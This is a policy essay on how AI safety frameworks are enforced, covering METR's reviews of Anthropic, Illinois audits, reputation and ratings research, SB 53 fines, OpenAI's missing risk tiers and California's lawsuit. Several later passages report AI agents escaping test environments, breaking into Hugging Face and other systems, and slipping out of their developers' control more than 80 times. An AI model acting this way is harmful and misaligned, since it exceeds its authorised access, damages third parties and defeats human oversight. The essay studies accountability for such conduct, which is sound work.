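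The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026, mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

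Readers of the public report could not have learned that last point, which is a good reason to let outsiders see more than the public does. The agreement that risk was low is less reassuring than it may seem, because it might not hold as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues also had to take Anthropic's account of its own tests largely on trust. METR's reviewers could judge only whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusions, whereas the colleges in Gujarat went back to the factory and measured the pollution again. If Anthropic had left out an inconvenient test, the reviewers would probably not have known.

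METR had much better access for two documents it published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research, because a developer whose models improve themselves quickly may have little time to notice new dangers.

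METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for this risk. Compliance reviews need findings like this because a company that underestimates its model can miss a threshold and so never apply the safeguards that go with it.

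Outside criticism can also lead a company to improve its own reports. METR (2026) reviewed a February version of Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and received another version on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version.

### The Illinois audits

Anthropic invited all of these reviews, but Illinois will make audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires large frontier developers to have independent outsiders audit their safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says that the audits start in 2028 and that no other state had required them before (*Illinois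 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

A yearly audit alone cannot make companies prove their systems safe before release, although PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes the law as forcing the largest companies to do so. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, so an auditor who comes once a year will see most models only after customers have begun to use them. The auditor can still check whether the company did the required tests before each launch, and the prospect of being caught may discourage it from skipping them.

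Compulsory audits can still be dishonest. Gujarat's old audits were also annual and compulsory, and a plant that failed to file one risked closure, but the auditors still faced pressure to be lenient. If developers in Illinois can choose their auditors and negotiate the fees, those auditors will face the same pressure. The state could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute. It could also ask another team to repeat a sample of the checks.

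### What a clean audit certifies

Even an honest auditor can certify only that a company met the standard it was audited against. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored poorly for content, so a company could comply fully with its framework while promising very little. The audits in Gujarat reduced pollution partly because the government had set the limits. If each plant had chosen its own limit, the dirtiest could have picked one above its current emissions, and an accurate auditor would have found it compliant.

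Compliance reviews might encourage companies to make weaker promises. A company that expects a strict review can reduce its risk of failing by doing more safety work or by deleting a demanding clause, and deleting the clause is cheaper. This is a strong reason to pair compliance reviews with adequacy reviews, or to have someone outside the company set a minimum standard. It is a weaker reason to drop compliance reviews, because without them outsiders cannot tell a company that keeps a demanding promise from one that only publishes it, and the careful company gets little credit for the extra cost.

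There is also no settled standard for judging adequacy. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify and that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Publishing it would help other companies copy methods that work and let readers judge whether the investigators had been too friendly to the company.

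Her argument applies better to some promises than to others. An auditor can already check dates and records to see whether a test took place before a release, but nobody can yet repeat a measurement of misalignment the way a college can repeat a reading of waste water.

Secrecy makes it harder for outside reviewers to publish their evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern if faster development is itself dangerous. METR saw little for the October review and could publish everything it wrote. It saw far more for the November assessment but had to withhold much of the evidence. Readers had to trust METR's judgement,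 but they at least knew that evidence was missing, because METR had kept the right to disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Every review contract should include that right. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could also read the full version.

Qualified reviewers are scarce, and the same few organisations keep doing the reviews. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025, and for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* it also assessed Google, Meta and OpenAI. The work may need fewer people than this suggests. A review that takes two and a half people eleven weeks requires 27.5 weeks of work. If five companies each needed four such reviews a year, that would be 550 weeks of work, or about twelve people working full time. But they would need to understand frontier models well enough to notice what a company had missed, and AI companies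 pay such people very well. With only two or three qualified groups, assigning them to companies at random would also achieve less than it did in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms took part.

Dependence on access is harder to overcome. SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be one because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed the social ties and its use of a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies.

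METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, although the company provided free use of its models. METR therefore avoided the most obvious pressure on the auditors in Gujarat, which was being paid by the companies they audited. The October review was also harsher than a captive auditor would be likely to write. But an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings even if it charges nothing, and one harsh review does not show how METR would behave if its findings threatened a major release.

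Companies also decide how much access to give. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. The assessors had little power to insist on more, because no law gave them a right to enter. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors when it dislikes their questions. Unless AI evaluators have similar protection, outsiders can't infer much from their continued presence about a company's willingness to hear bad news.

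## When reputation makes organisations keep their word

Outside reviewers can show that an organisation broke a safety promise, but if no law punishes the breach, the organisation has little to lose except other people's trust. The prospect of losing that trust deters a breach only if outsiders notice the breach and trace it to the right organisation. Someone whose money, work or cooperation the organisation needs must also care about the breach, and the organisation must lose more than it gained by breaking its word.

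The first three conditions determine the expected loss:

expected loss = chance that outsiders notice × chance that they blame the right company × value of what they withdraw

Suppose a company can earn $30 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a month early. Outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing and, if they do, an 80% chance of blaming the right company, which would then lose $50 million of business. The expected loss is $20 million, so skipping the test is profitable. If an outside review makes discovery certain, the expected loss rises to $40 million and the company is better off running the test. But if its customers don't care about the test, the loss is zero however good the review is.

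### What a good reputation is worth

In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) explained why even a purely selfish government might keep its treaties. Other governments offer more in return for a promise they expect it to keep, so a reliable government gets better terms in later negotiations. It will accept some loss now to protect those terms, and a larger loss if it expects to negotiate often.

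In Guzman's model, conduct changes a reputation only when it surprises people. Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. If a government in the middle of a civil war neglects an environmental treaty because its inspectors cannot travel safely, it loses no trust, since nobody expected it to comply.

The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose people expect a company with a good reputation to keep any promise that costs it up to $50 million, and one with a bad reputation to keep only those that cost up to $10 million. If a promise costs $30 million, the first company damages its reputation by breaking it, while the second loses nothing by breaking it and gains trust by keeping it. If the promise costs $100 million, people expect both companies to break it, so neither loses trust by doing so.

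Reputation therefore does the least to make organisations keep their most expensive promises, such as a promise to stop developing a profitable model. Its effect also weakens as breaches become common, because each one surprises people less. Guzman assumes that observers know what keeping a promise costs, which he acknowledges is a strong assumption. Outsiders seldom know what a month's delay would cost an AI company.

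### One reputation or several

Four years earlier, Downs and Jones (2002) had argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a government has many reputations. They illustrate this with a teenager who says he can build a website but turns out to be a poor programmer. A neighbour who has known him for years won't let him teach programming, but will still trust him to look after the house.

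By their account, a breach should reduce trust in another agreement only if the same kinds of events make both agreements burdensome to keep and the government values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. Suppose one treaty is worth 100 to a government and another is worth 20. If the burden of keeping each rises to 50, the government will break the second treaty and keep the first. The breach gives its partners in the first treaty no reason to trust it less.

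The United States, for example, was behind on its United Nations dues while it paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organisation judged it by its payments to that organisation. NATO allies fought together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while disputing the banana trade. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. Downs and Jones add that scholars have recorded almost no cases in which a breach in one field ruined a government's reputation in all the others.

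Guzman replies that separate reputations can make governments more reliable in the fields they care about. If only trade conduct affects a government's reputation in trade, each broken trade promise damages that reputation more. He accepts that the government then has less reason to keep its promises in fields where it wants few future agreements.

Both accounts suggest that an AI company could keep its promises to its largest customers while being careless about those it makes to the public. A bank that buys a chatbot wants the service to work and its data to stay private. If the supplier publishes a biological risk report a month late, the bank learns little about either. The bank would be more alarmed by an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, because the same thing could happen on the bank's own network.

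Downs and Jones expect new governments to be more careful about keeping their word, because they have no record to show that a breach in one field is a poor guide to their conduct in another. If the same is true of companies, a young AI developer has more to lose by breaking a promise than an established developer does. But xAI, founded in 2023, has one of the weaker safety records in the industry, so being new evidently doesn't make a company careful if it sees little value in a reputation for safety.

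### When rivals share a reputation

A company can also lose trust because of something a competitor did. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called the reputation that companies in an industry share a "reputation commons", by analogy with a common pasture that any one farmer can ruin for everyone. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects evidence from share prices. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company recalling them. After the Three Mile Island accident, electrical utilities lost value as a group.

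Outsiders often cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, and they assume that companies in the same business work in similar ways. Governments sometimes penalise a whole industry because they cannot tell which companies are at fault. The United States, for example, charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish who had filled them.

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to adopt a joint safety code, but each is also tempted to leave the work to the others. Suppose an industry has 20 companies, and a safety programme costs each company $10 million. Each programme prevents $40 million of reputational damage that all 20 would share equally, so the company that pays for it gets back only $2 million. Acting alone, no company would pay. If all 20 paid, each would spend $10 million and avoid $40 million of damage. Each would still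 do better if the other 19 paid and it didn't, because it would save $10 million and lose only $2 million.

Barnett and King found that an accident at one American chemical company did more damage to other companies' share prices after the Bhopal disaster, and less after the industry founded Responsible Care. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* quotes King calling the programme a financial success, though his other research had found that members did not improve their performance. He worries that such schemes gain "undue credence". Fading memories of Bhopal may partly explain why the damage shrank. But if the programme did reassure investors without making plants cleaner, it reduced the pressure on companies to clean them up. A joint code for AI companies could have the same effect if outsiders treat membership as proof of safety.

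Expert criticism may eventually have improved Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited research by him and Lenox with directly helping the programme fulfil its promise. This is King's own summary of the report, and the association had other reasons to tighten its rules, but it is a plausible example of researchers tracing poor conduct to a scheme's members when the public could not.

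### How companies and governments respond to poor grades

Ratings can help outsiders tell organisations apart. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied environmental ratings meant to help investors choose "socially responsible" companies. The rating agency had expanded its coverage, which let them examine how several hundred companies behaved once it began to rate more of them. They expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain from improving.

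Companies with poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than other companies did. Some might have improved without a rating, since King and Lenox found that dirty companies tend to improve faster anyway. But emissions measure conduct, so the study is better evidence of real change than a count of new policies would be. Rowley, Shipilov and Greve argue in *Board reform versus profits* that companies give public ratings a lower priority than their profit goals, which would explain why cheap improvements come first.

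Governments also respond to grades. Every year since 2001, the US State Department has graded other countries' efforts against human trafficking. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) used data from 2000 to 2011 to test whether these grades led countries to pass laws that ban all forms of trafficking and set minimum prison sentences of several years.

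They estimated how likely a country without such a law was to pass one in any given year, allowing for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, how many neighbouring countries already had a law, and whether it had ratified the United Nations protocol on trafficking. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a law as countries outside it. The table compares countries at each grade with countries outside the report.

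| Grade | Share of all grades given | Yearly likelihood of passing a law, compared with ungraded countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18% | 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | about 50% | 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 21% | 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 11% | 7.2 times |

Comparing graded countries with one another is more informative than comparing them with ungraded ones, because the State Department at first graded only countries where it had reliable information about a significant trafficking problem. A country on the watch list was about 2.6 times as likely to pass a law as one in Tier 2. A country's first drop to the watch list or below had a small estimated effect in the first year, which could have been due to chance, but by the third year it had roughly doubled the country's yearly likelihood of passing a law.

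The United States did not assign grades at random, so it might have criticised countries that were about to act anyway. Kelley and Simmons found little sign of this. Governments with poor grades tended to be more corrupt and more repressive, which made them less likely to pass a new law. They had also ratified the United Nations protocol more often, which made a new law more likely, but Kelley and Simmons controlled for ratification. Their results also held without the European Union or the first four years of the report.

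Repressive governments responded least. Each step down on the civil liberties scale reduced the yearly likelihood of a new law by roughly 13% to 20%. Local activists and newspapers can use a bad grade against an open government, but a repressive one has less to fear from them. Grades can also affect individual officials. Pakistan's interior ministry publicly took credit for the country's move up from the watch list and named the minister responsible.

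Reputation was probably not the only cause, because the United States could cut some aid to countries with the worst grades. But it rarely did, and being in the report was associated with new laws even in countries that received no American aid. The grader's credibility matters too. Neha Misra of the Solidarity Center warns in its *Advocates Worry About Trump Administration’s Human Trafficking Report* that if the rankings stop meaning anything, the pressure on reputations disappears.

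Kelley and Simmons measured whether governments passed laws, not whether trafficking fell. A government can pass a law and never enforce it.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 shows how an AI company responded to public criticism for failing to meet an obligation. In 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report, including safety evaluations, on every major public model more powerful than the best one then available. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) considered the promise almost certain to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had also promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments and to explain the role outsiders played in them.

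The main events, according to their article, a later one by Nolan and a report by TIME, were:

- **25 March:** Google released the model without a safety report. Within days, it made the model available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.
- **2 April:** A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- **16 April:** Google published a short model card that said little about safety tests.
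- **28 April:** Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. It reported significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.
- **29 August:** Sixty British parliamentarians published a letter accusing Google of a breach of trust.

The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their work. The first request would have ended the dispute over whether an "experimental" release needed a report.

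Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that the testers had included the UK AI Security Institute and three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it had given the government institute access only after the release. The protest and the journalists' questions therefore led Google to disclose some of the missing information, but in its reply it granted none of the three requests.

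Outsiders noticed within days that the report was missing, and nobody doubted that Google was responsible. Journalists and politicians clearly cared, but none of them bought enough from Google to penalise it for the delay, and the British government had postponed its plans to regulate AI. Other companies' lapses also made Google's less surprising. In Guzman's terms, the more of these lapses people see, the less trust a company loses over the next one. OpenAI's Deep Research report had been late, critics called Meta's report on Llama 4 thin, and xAI had released Grok 4 in July without a safety report.

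In February 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, which suggests better reporting. But California's SB 53 had already made such reports compulsory, so the improvement can't be credited to the parliamentarians. That same month, the Midas Project was asking whether Google had properly evaluated its Deep Think update, so it was still unclear, despite the earlier criticism, when a new version needs new tests.

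### Have public grades made AI companies safer?

The strongest claim that public grades influence AI companies comes from Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, one of the graders. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he says the institute's survey is already affecting companies' internal discussions. As evidence, he cites the number of companies that now answer it, compared with little or no interest at first. The article gives no example of a company adding a test or delaying a release because of a grade.

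Meta may have responded to its poor grades. It rose from sixth to fourth place in the July 2026 index, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with a framework that describes risks in more detail. But the institute also notes that five companies, including Meta, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the deadlines alone could explain the change.

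Other companies responded differently. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and did not answer the latest survey. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. Ranking in the top three did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from weakening their pledges to pause, and they kept those places.

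A company that answers a survey and publishes a longer framework is disclosing more, but this is evidence of greater safety only if it also tests more thoroughly, fixes more problems or holds back a dangerous model. A grader could check for more thorough testing by recording how many days outside testers had with each model before its release. If a company increased this from three days to 20 after a poor grade, while companies with better grades changed nothing, the grade would be a likely cause. With only nine companies in the index, one such case would be weak evidence, but stronger than a change in rank.

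### Employees, customers and shareholders

Employees can notice breaches that never become public, and AI companies find skilled people hard to replace. A safety team that threatens to resign may therefore have more influence than 60 parliamentarians. But some employees cannot speak freely. The Future of Life Institute says Meta undermines a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Resignations can also backfire. When David Robinson left OpenAI and criticised its culture, outsiders learned of his concerns, but the company lost someone who could have raised them internally.

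Business customers can do a supplier more financial damage, but many of the harms that safety frameworks address would fall on other people. A customer may also want fewer safeguards. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, then lost the contract. Customers are more likely to support a safety promise if breaking it would put their own data or systems at risk. They could also write the promise into their contracts, so that a supplier that skips a test loses a payment as well as goodwill.

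Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest flotation on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Even a slight loss of confidence among its new shareholders could be expensive, since a 0.5% fall in the value of a trillion-dollar company is $5 billion. Shareholders may also sue if they believe a company misled them about its safety work. But they also profit from early releases, and they may ignore a skipped test that has not yet hurt anybody, since the research on recalls and nuclear accidents shows only that investors react to visible harm.

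Because Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, researchers can measure how investors react to news of a breach by comparing the share price with the wider market:

abnormal return = the company's return − the return expected from the market's movement

If Anthropic's shares fall by 4% on a day when the market's movement would predict a fall of 1%, the abnormal return is −3%. The comparison should use the whole stock market because other AI companies may share the damage. If Anthropic and its rivals all fell by 4%, comparing Anthropic only with its rivals would make it look as if investors had not reacted.

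## What legal force, inspection and penalties change

A legal penalty costs an organisation money even if none of its customers or investors cares about the breach. An organisation that weighs only its own costs will keep a safety promise if

cost of complying < chance of detection × penalty + other expected losses

The other losses include departing customers, private lawsuits, lawyers' bills and court orders. The chance of detection here means the chance that the company pays. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing a skipped test, the state sues in 40% of the cases they notice, and it wins half of its lawsuits. The company then pays for 10% of skipped tests, so if the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty for skipping a test is $100,000.

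A moderate penalty can deter companies more than an enormous one if they doubt that the enormous one will be imposed. In theory, a government can double the expected penalty by doubling either the fine or the chance of detection, and raising the fine is cheaper because it requires no more inspectors. But officials and judges may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine for a missing document, and the FDA apparently never imposed the large fines it can charge for late trial results.

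### What a $1 million fine can deter

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

The comparison shows that one maximum fine would not threaten Anthropic's finances, but the fine could still affect some decisions. To deter a breach, it has to outweigh only what the company gains from that breach. Revenue is a poor measure of that gain. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and a company that delays a new model by a day does not lose a day's revenue, because customers keep paying for the older ones.

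For some breaches, that gain is small. If writing a required report costs $50,000 in staff time, an expected penalty of $100,000 is enough to make the report worth writing. The gain from skipping a test that would delay a release can be much larger. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 2%, or about $3.7 million a day. A promised test that took ten days would then cost $37 million in revenue. A $1 million fine could not outweigh that even if the company were certain to pay it. With a 10% chance of paying, the fine would have to exceed $370 million.

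A small fine may therefore be enough to make companies publish documents but not to make them hold back a model. But the maximum applies to each violation, so the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Other losses could also be much larger than the fine, because a judge's finding that a company broke a safety law would give shareholders grounds to sue and would be hard to explain to a government customer.

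### Promises to self-police under the Clean Air Act

The inequality assumes that every organisation decides by calculation, but some evidence suggests that how regulators apply pressure matters as well as how much they apply. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when a facility that promises to police itself goes on to do it.

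Under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation, discloses it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another can escape most or all of the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that uses the policy therefore admits to one violation and promises to look for others.

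Short and Toffel compared facilities that had made this promise with matched facilities that had not. Matching means choosing a comparison group that resembled the participants beforehand in whatever researchers can measure. The study then looked at whether government inspectors later found a facility free of violations.

Facilities that promised without a direct threat of sanctions had 3.1 times the odds of a clean inspection after the promise, and those that regulators inspected frequently had 2.8 times the odds. Facilities that promised under a direct threat showed no significant gain, and facilities with a history of violations improved more slowly than the rest.

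With p as the chance of a clean inspection,

odds = p / (1 − p)

If a facility has an 80% chance of passing an inspection clean, its odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying those odds by 3.1 gives 12.4, which is a chance of about 93%. The odds have more than tripled, but the chance has risen by only 13 percentage points. The same odds ratio would take a facility from 50% to 76%, a gain of 26 points. Two groups with equal odds ratios can therefore have improved by very different amounts if their starting rates differed.

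The figure of 2.8 measures what the promise added at facilities that inspectors were already visiting often. It does not measure the effect of inspection, because frequent visits may also have improved the facilities that made no promise. The groups behind 3.1 and 2.8 also overlap, since a facility can have frequent inspections and no direct threat. The two figures therefore do not show that leaving facilities alone works slightly better than inspecting them.

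The lack of a significant gain under direct threat doesn't show that a threat makes promises less effective. Suppose the estimate for such a group were 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.6. The interval includes 1, so the gain could be due to chance, but it also includes 3.1, so the threatened facilities might have improved as much as the others. Researchers have to test the difference between the groups directly, not just note that only one result is significant.

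Short and Toffel think that the threat of penalties undermines the sense of duty that makes an organisation police itself. A factory manager who promises to do so in order to avoid a penalty has got what he wanted as soon as the regulator accepts the promise. This is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, with the promise made to satisfy the regulator. Another explanation is that regulators threaten the facilities they have most reason to distrust. The researchers matched facilities to remove that difference, but they could match only on what they could measure. Inspectors may also check a facility less closely when it has recently admitted violations, which would make its promise seem more effective than it was.

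The study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned promises or threats at random. Still, it fits that experiment in that the promise was followed by better conduct at facilities that were regularly inspected. Past violators improved more slowly, so a regulator who accepts a new promise from a company with a bad record instead of inspecting it may be relying on promises where they work least well.

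### What the laws on AI frameworks require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. The European Union reaches a similar result through a voluntary code attached to a binding law.

| Rules | Developers covered | Framework duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Write, publish and follow a framework | In force since January 2026 |
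| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework | Registration open; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Write and follow a framework, and send it to the EU's AI Office | Open to signatories since 2025 |

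SB 53 specifies the topics that a company's framework must cover but hardly any of its content. The company must describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests for them, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. The framework must also cover risks from models that only the company's own staff use. But the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. It can change the framework at any time but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how it is carrying out the framework.

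In California, only the attorney general can sue for the $1 million penalties. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1.8 billion. Even a 10% chance of paying that would outweigh the hypothetical $37 million cost of delay, though regulators seldom impose the maximum.

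The European fine is for breaching the AI Act, not the code itself. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, must show this another way. The Act's timetable let the Commission fine these providers from August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it sets no minimum revenue, so it can apply to smaller companies.

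The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way for legislators to gather evidence before they commit to detailed rules, with government bodies verifying what companies claim. The law was never meant to work mainly through fear of fines. In carrying it out, California still has to settle, among other questions, how detailed a framework must be, which will determine how much there is to verify.

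SB 53 also lacks the routine inspections under which the facilities in Short and Toffel's study kept their promises. The attorney general has to learn of a possible breach from a whistleblower, a journalist, a watchdog or the company itself. The state laws may also be overridden, and a company that expects this has less reason to fear their penalties. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

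### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of having broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's legal compliance document from May.

In that document, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier required particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these three releases didn't give a tier for any of the four risks.

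OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices align with the regulations. This answer is plausible for weapons and cyberattacks, which both documents cover. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks and published the evaluations behind the rating, so readers learned more from the system card than they would have from the rating alone.

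The answer is weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the *Preparedness Framework* has no assessment of that risk, so a rating under it cannot replace the missing tier. SB 53 also treats a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if it could cause deaths or damage on a large enough scale. The omission came in the months when OpenAI's agents were breaking into other organisations' systems.

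OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. The four risks are the ones the European code singles out, and signatories report on them to the AI Office, not to the public. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carries out under its framework, and their results. If OpenAI assessed its models for loss of control, it owed the public a summary of what it found, and if it made no such assessment, it failed to follow the framework. Its best remaining defence is that other passages in its system cards amount to such a summary under a different name. Its position is stronger on harmful manipulation, which is not in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, although OpenAI must still follow the whole framework.

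This dispute is easier to judge than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex in February, which was about what an ambiguous clause required, because anyone can check three documents for a tier. The size of a penalty is less clear. A court might count one violation for each model, with a maximum of $3 million, or one for each missing tier, with a maximum of $12 million. OpenAI could have avoided either penalty by adding a page to each system card, so even a modest fine ought to prevent this kind of breach. The breach apparently happened anyway, which points to confusion about which document governed the releases or a belief that the state would not act.

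### California's lawsuit

California did act on a different matter, the break-in at Hugging Face. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the break-in in August 2026. At the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, while his department continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

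In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. He alleges that the company deliberately omitted or removed safeguards from experimental models, and that it used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He says it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control but did not follow its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

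The last allegation closely resembles a breach of SB 53, but the complaint's title page instead cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 could still play a role, since the state can use the unfair competition law against conduct that another statute forbids. Bonta probably chose the older laws because they give him stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while a judge who finds a public nuisance can order the company to end it. An order to stop training certain models until their test environment is secure could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million.

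California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading statement to a customer as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising. A California developer that breaks a safety promise therefore faces a larger legal risk from these laws than from the one written for frontier AI.

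The case also shows that legal force can get a company to disclose more than it has published. OpenAI had publicly described 21 cases of misbehaving agents by late October. According to the complaint, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but the larger one emerged only after a state with subpoena power asked.

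Bonta still accuses OpenAI of obstruction. He says it withheld details of the full range of incidents and answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If he is right, a company with enough lawyers can delay an investigator for months, while new models come out every few weeks. An inspector with a standing right to see the records would not have to fight for access at the start of each inquiry.

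Private groups are suing under the same law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over their agents' break-ins. They ask for court orders, not money. They could not have sued under SB 53. The unfair competition law allows private suits, but only by plaintiffs who lost money or property because of the conduct, which may be hard for an advocacy group to show when the agents broke into someone else's computers.

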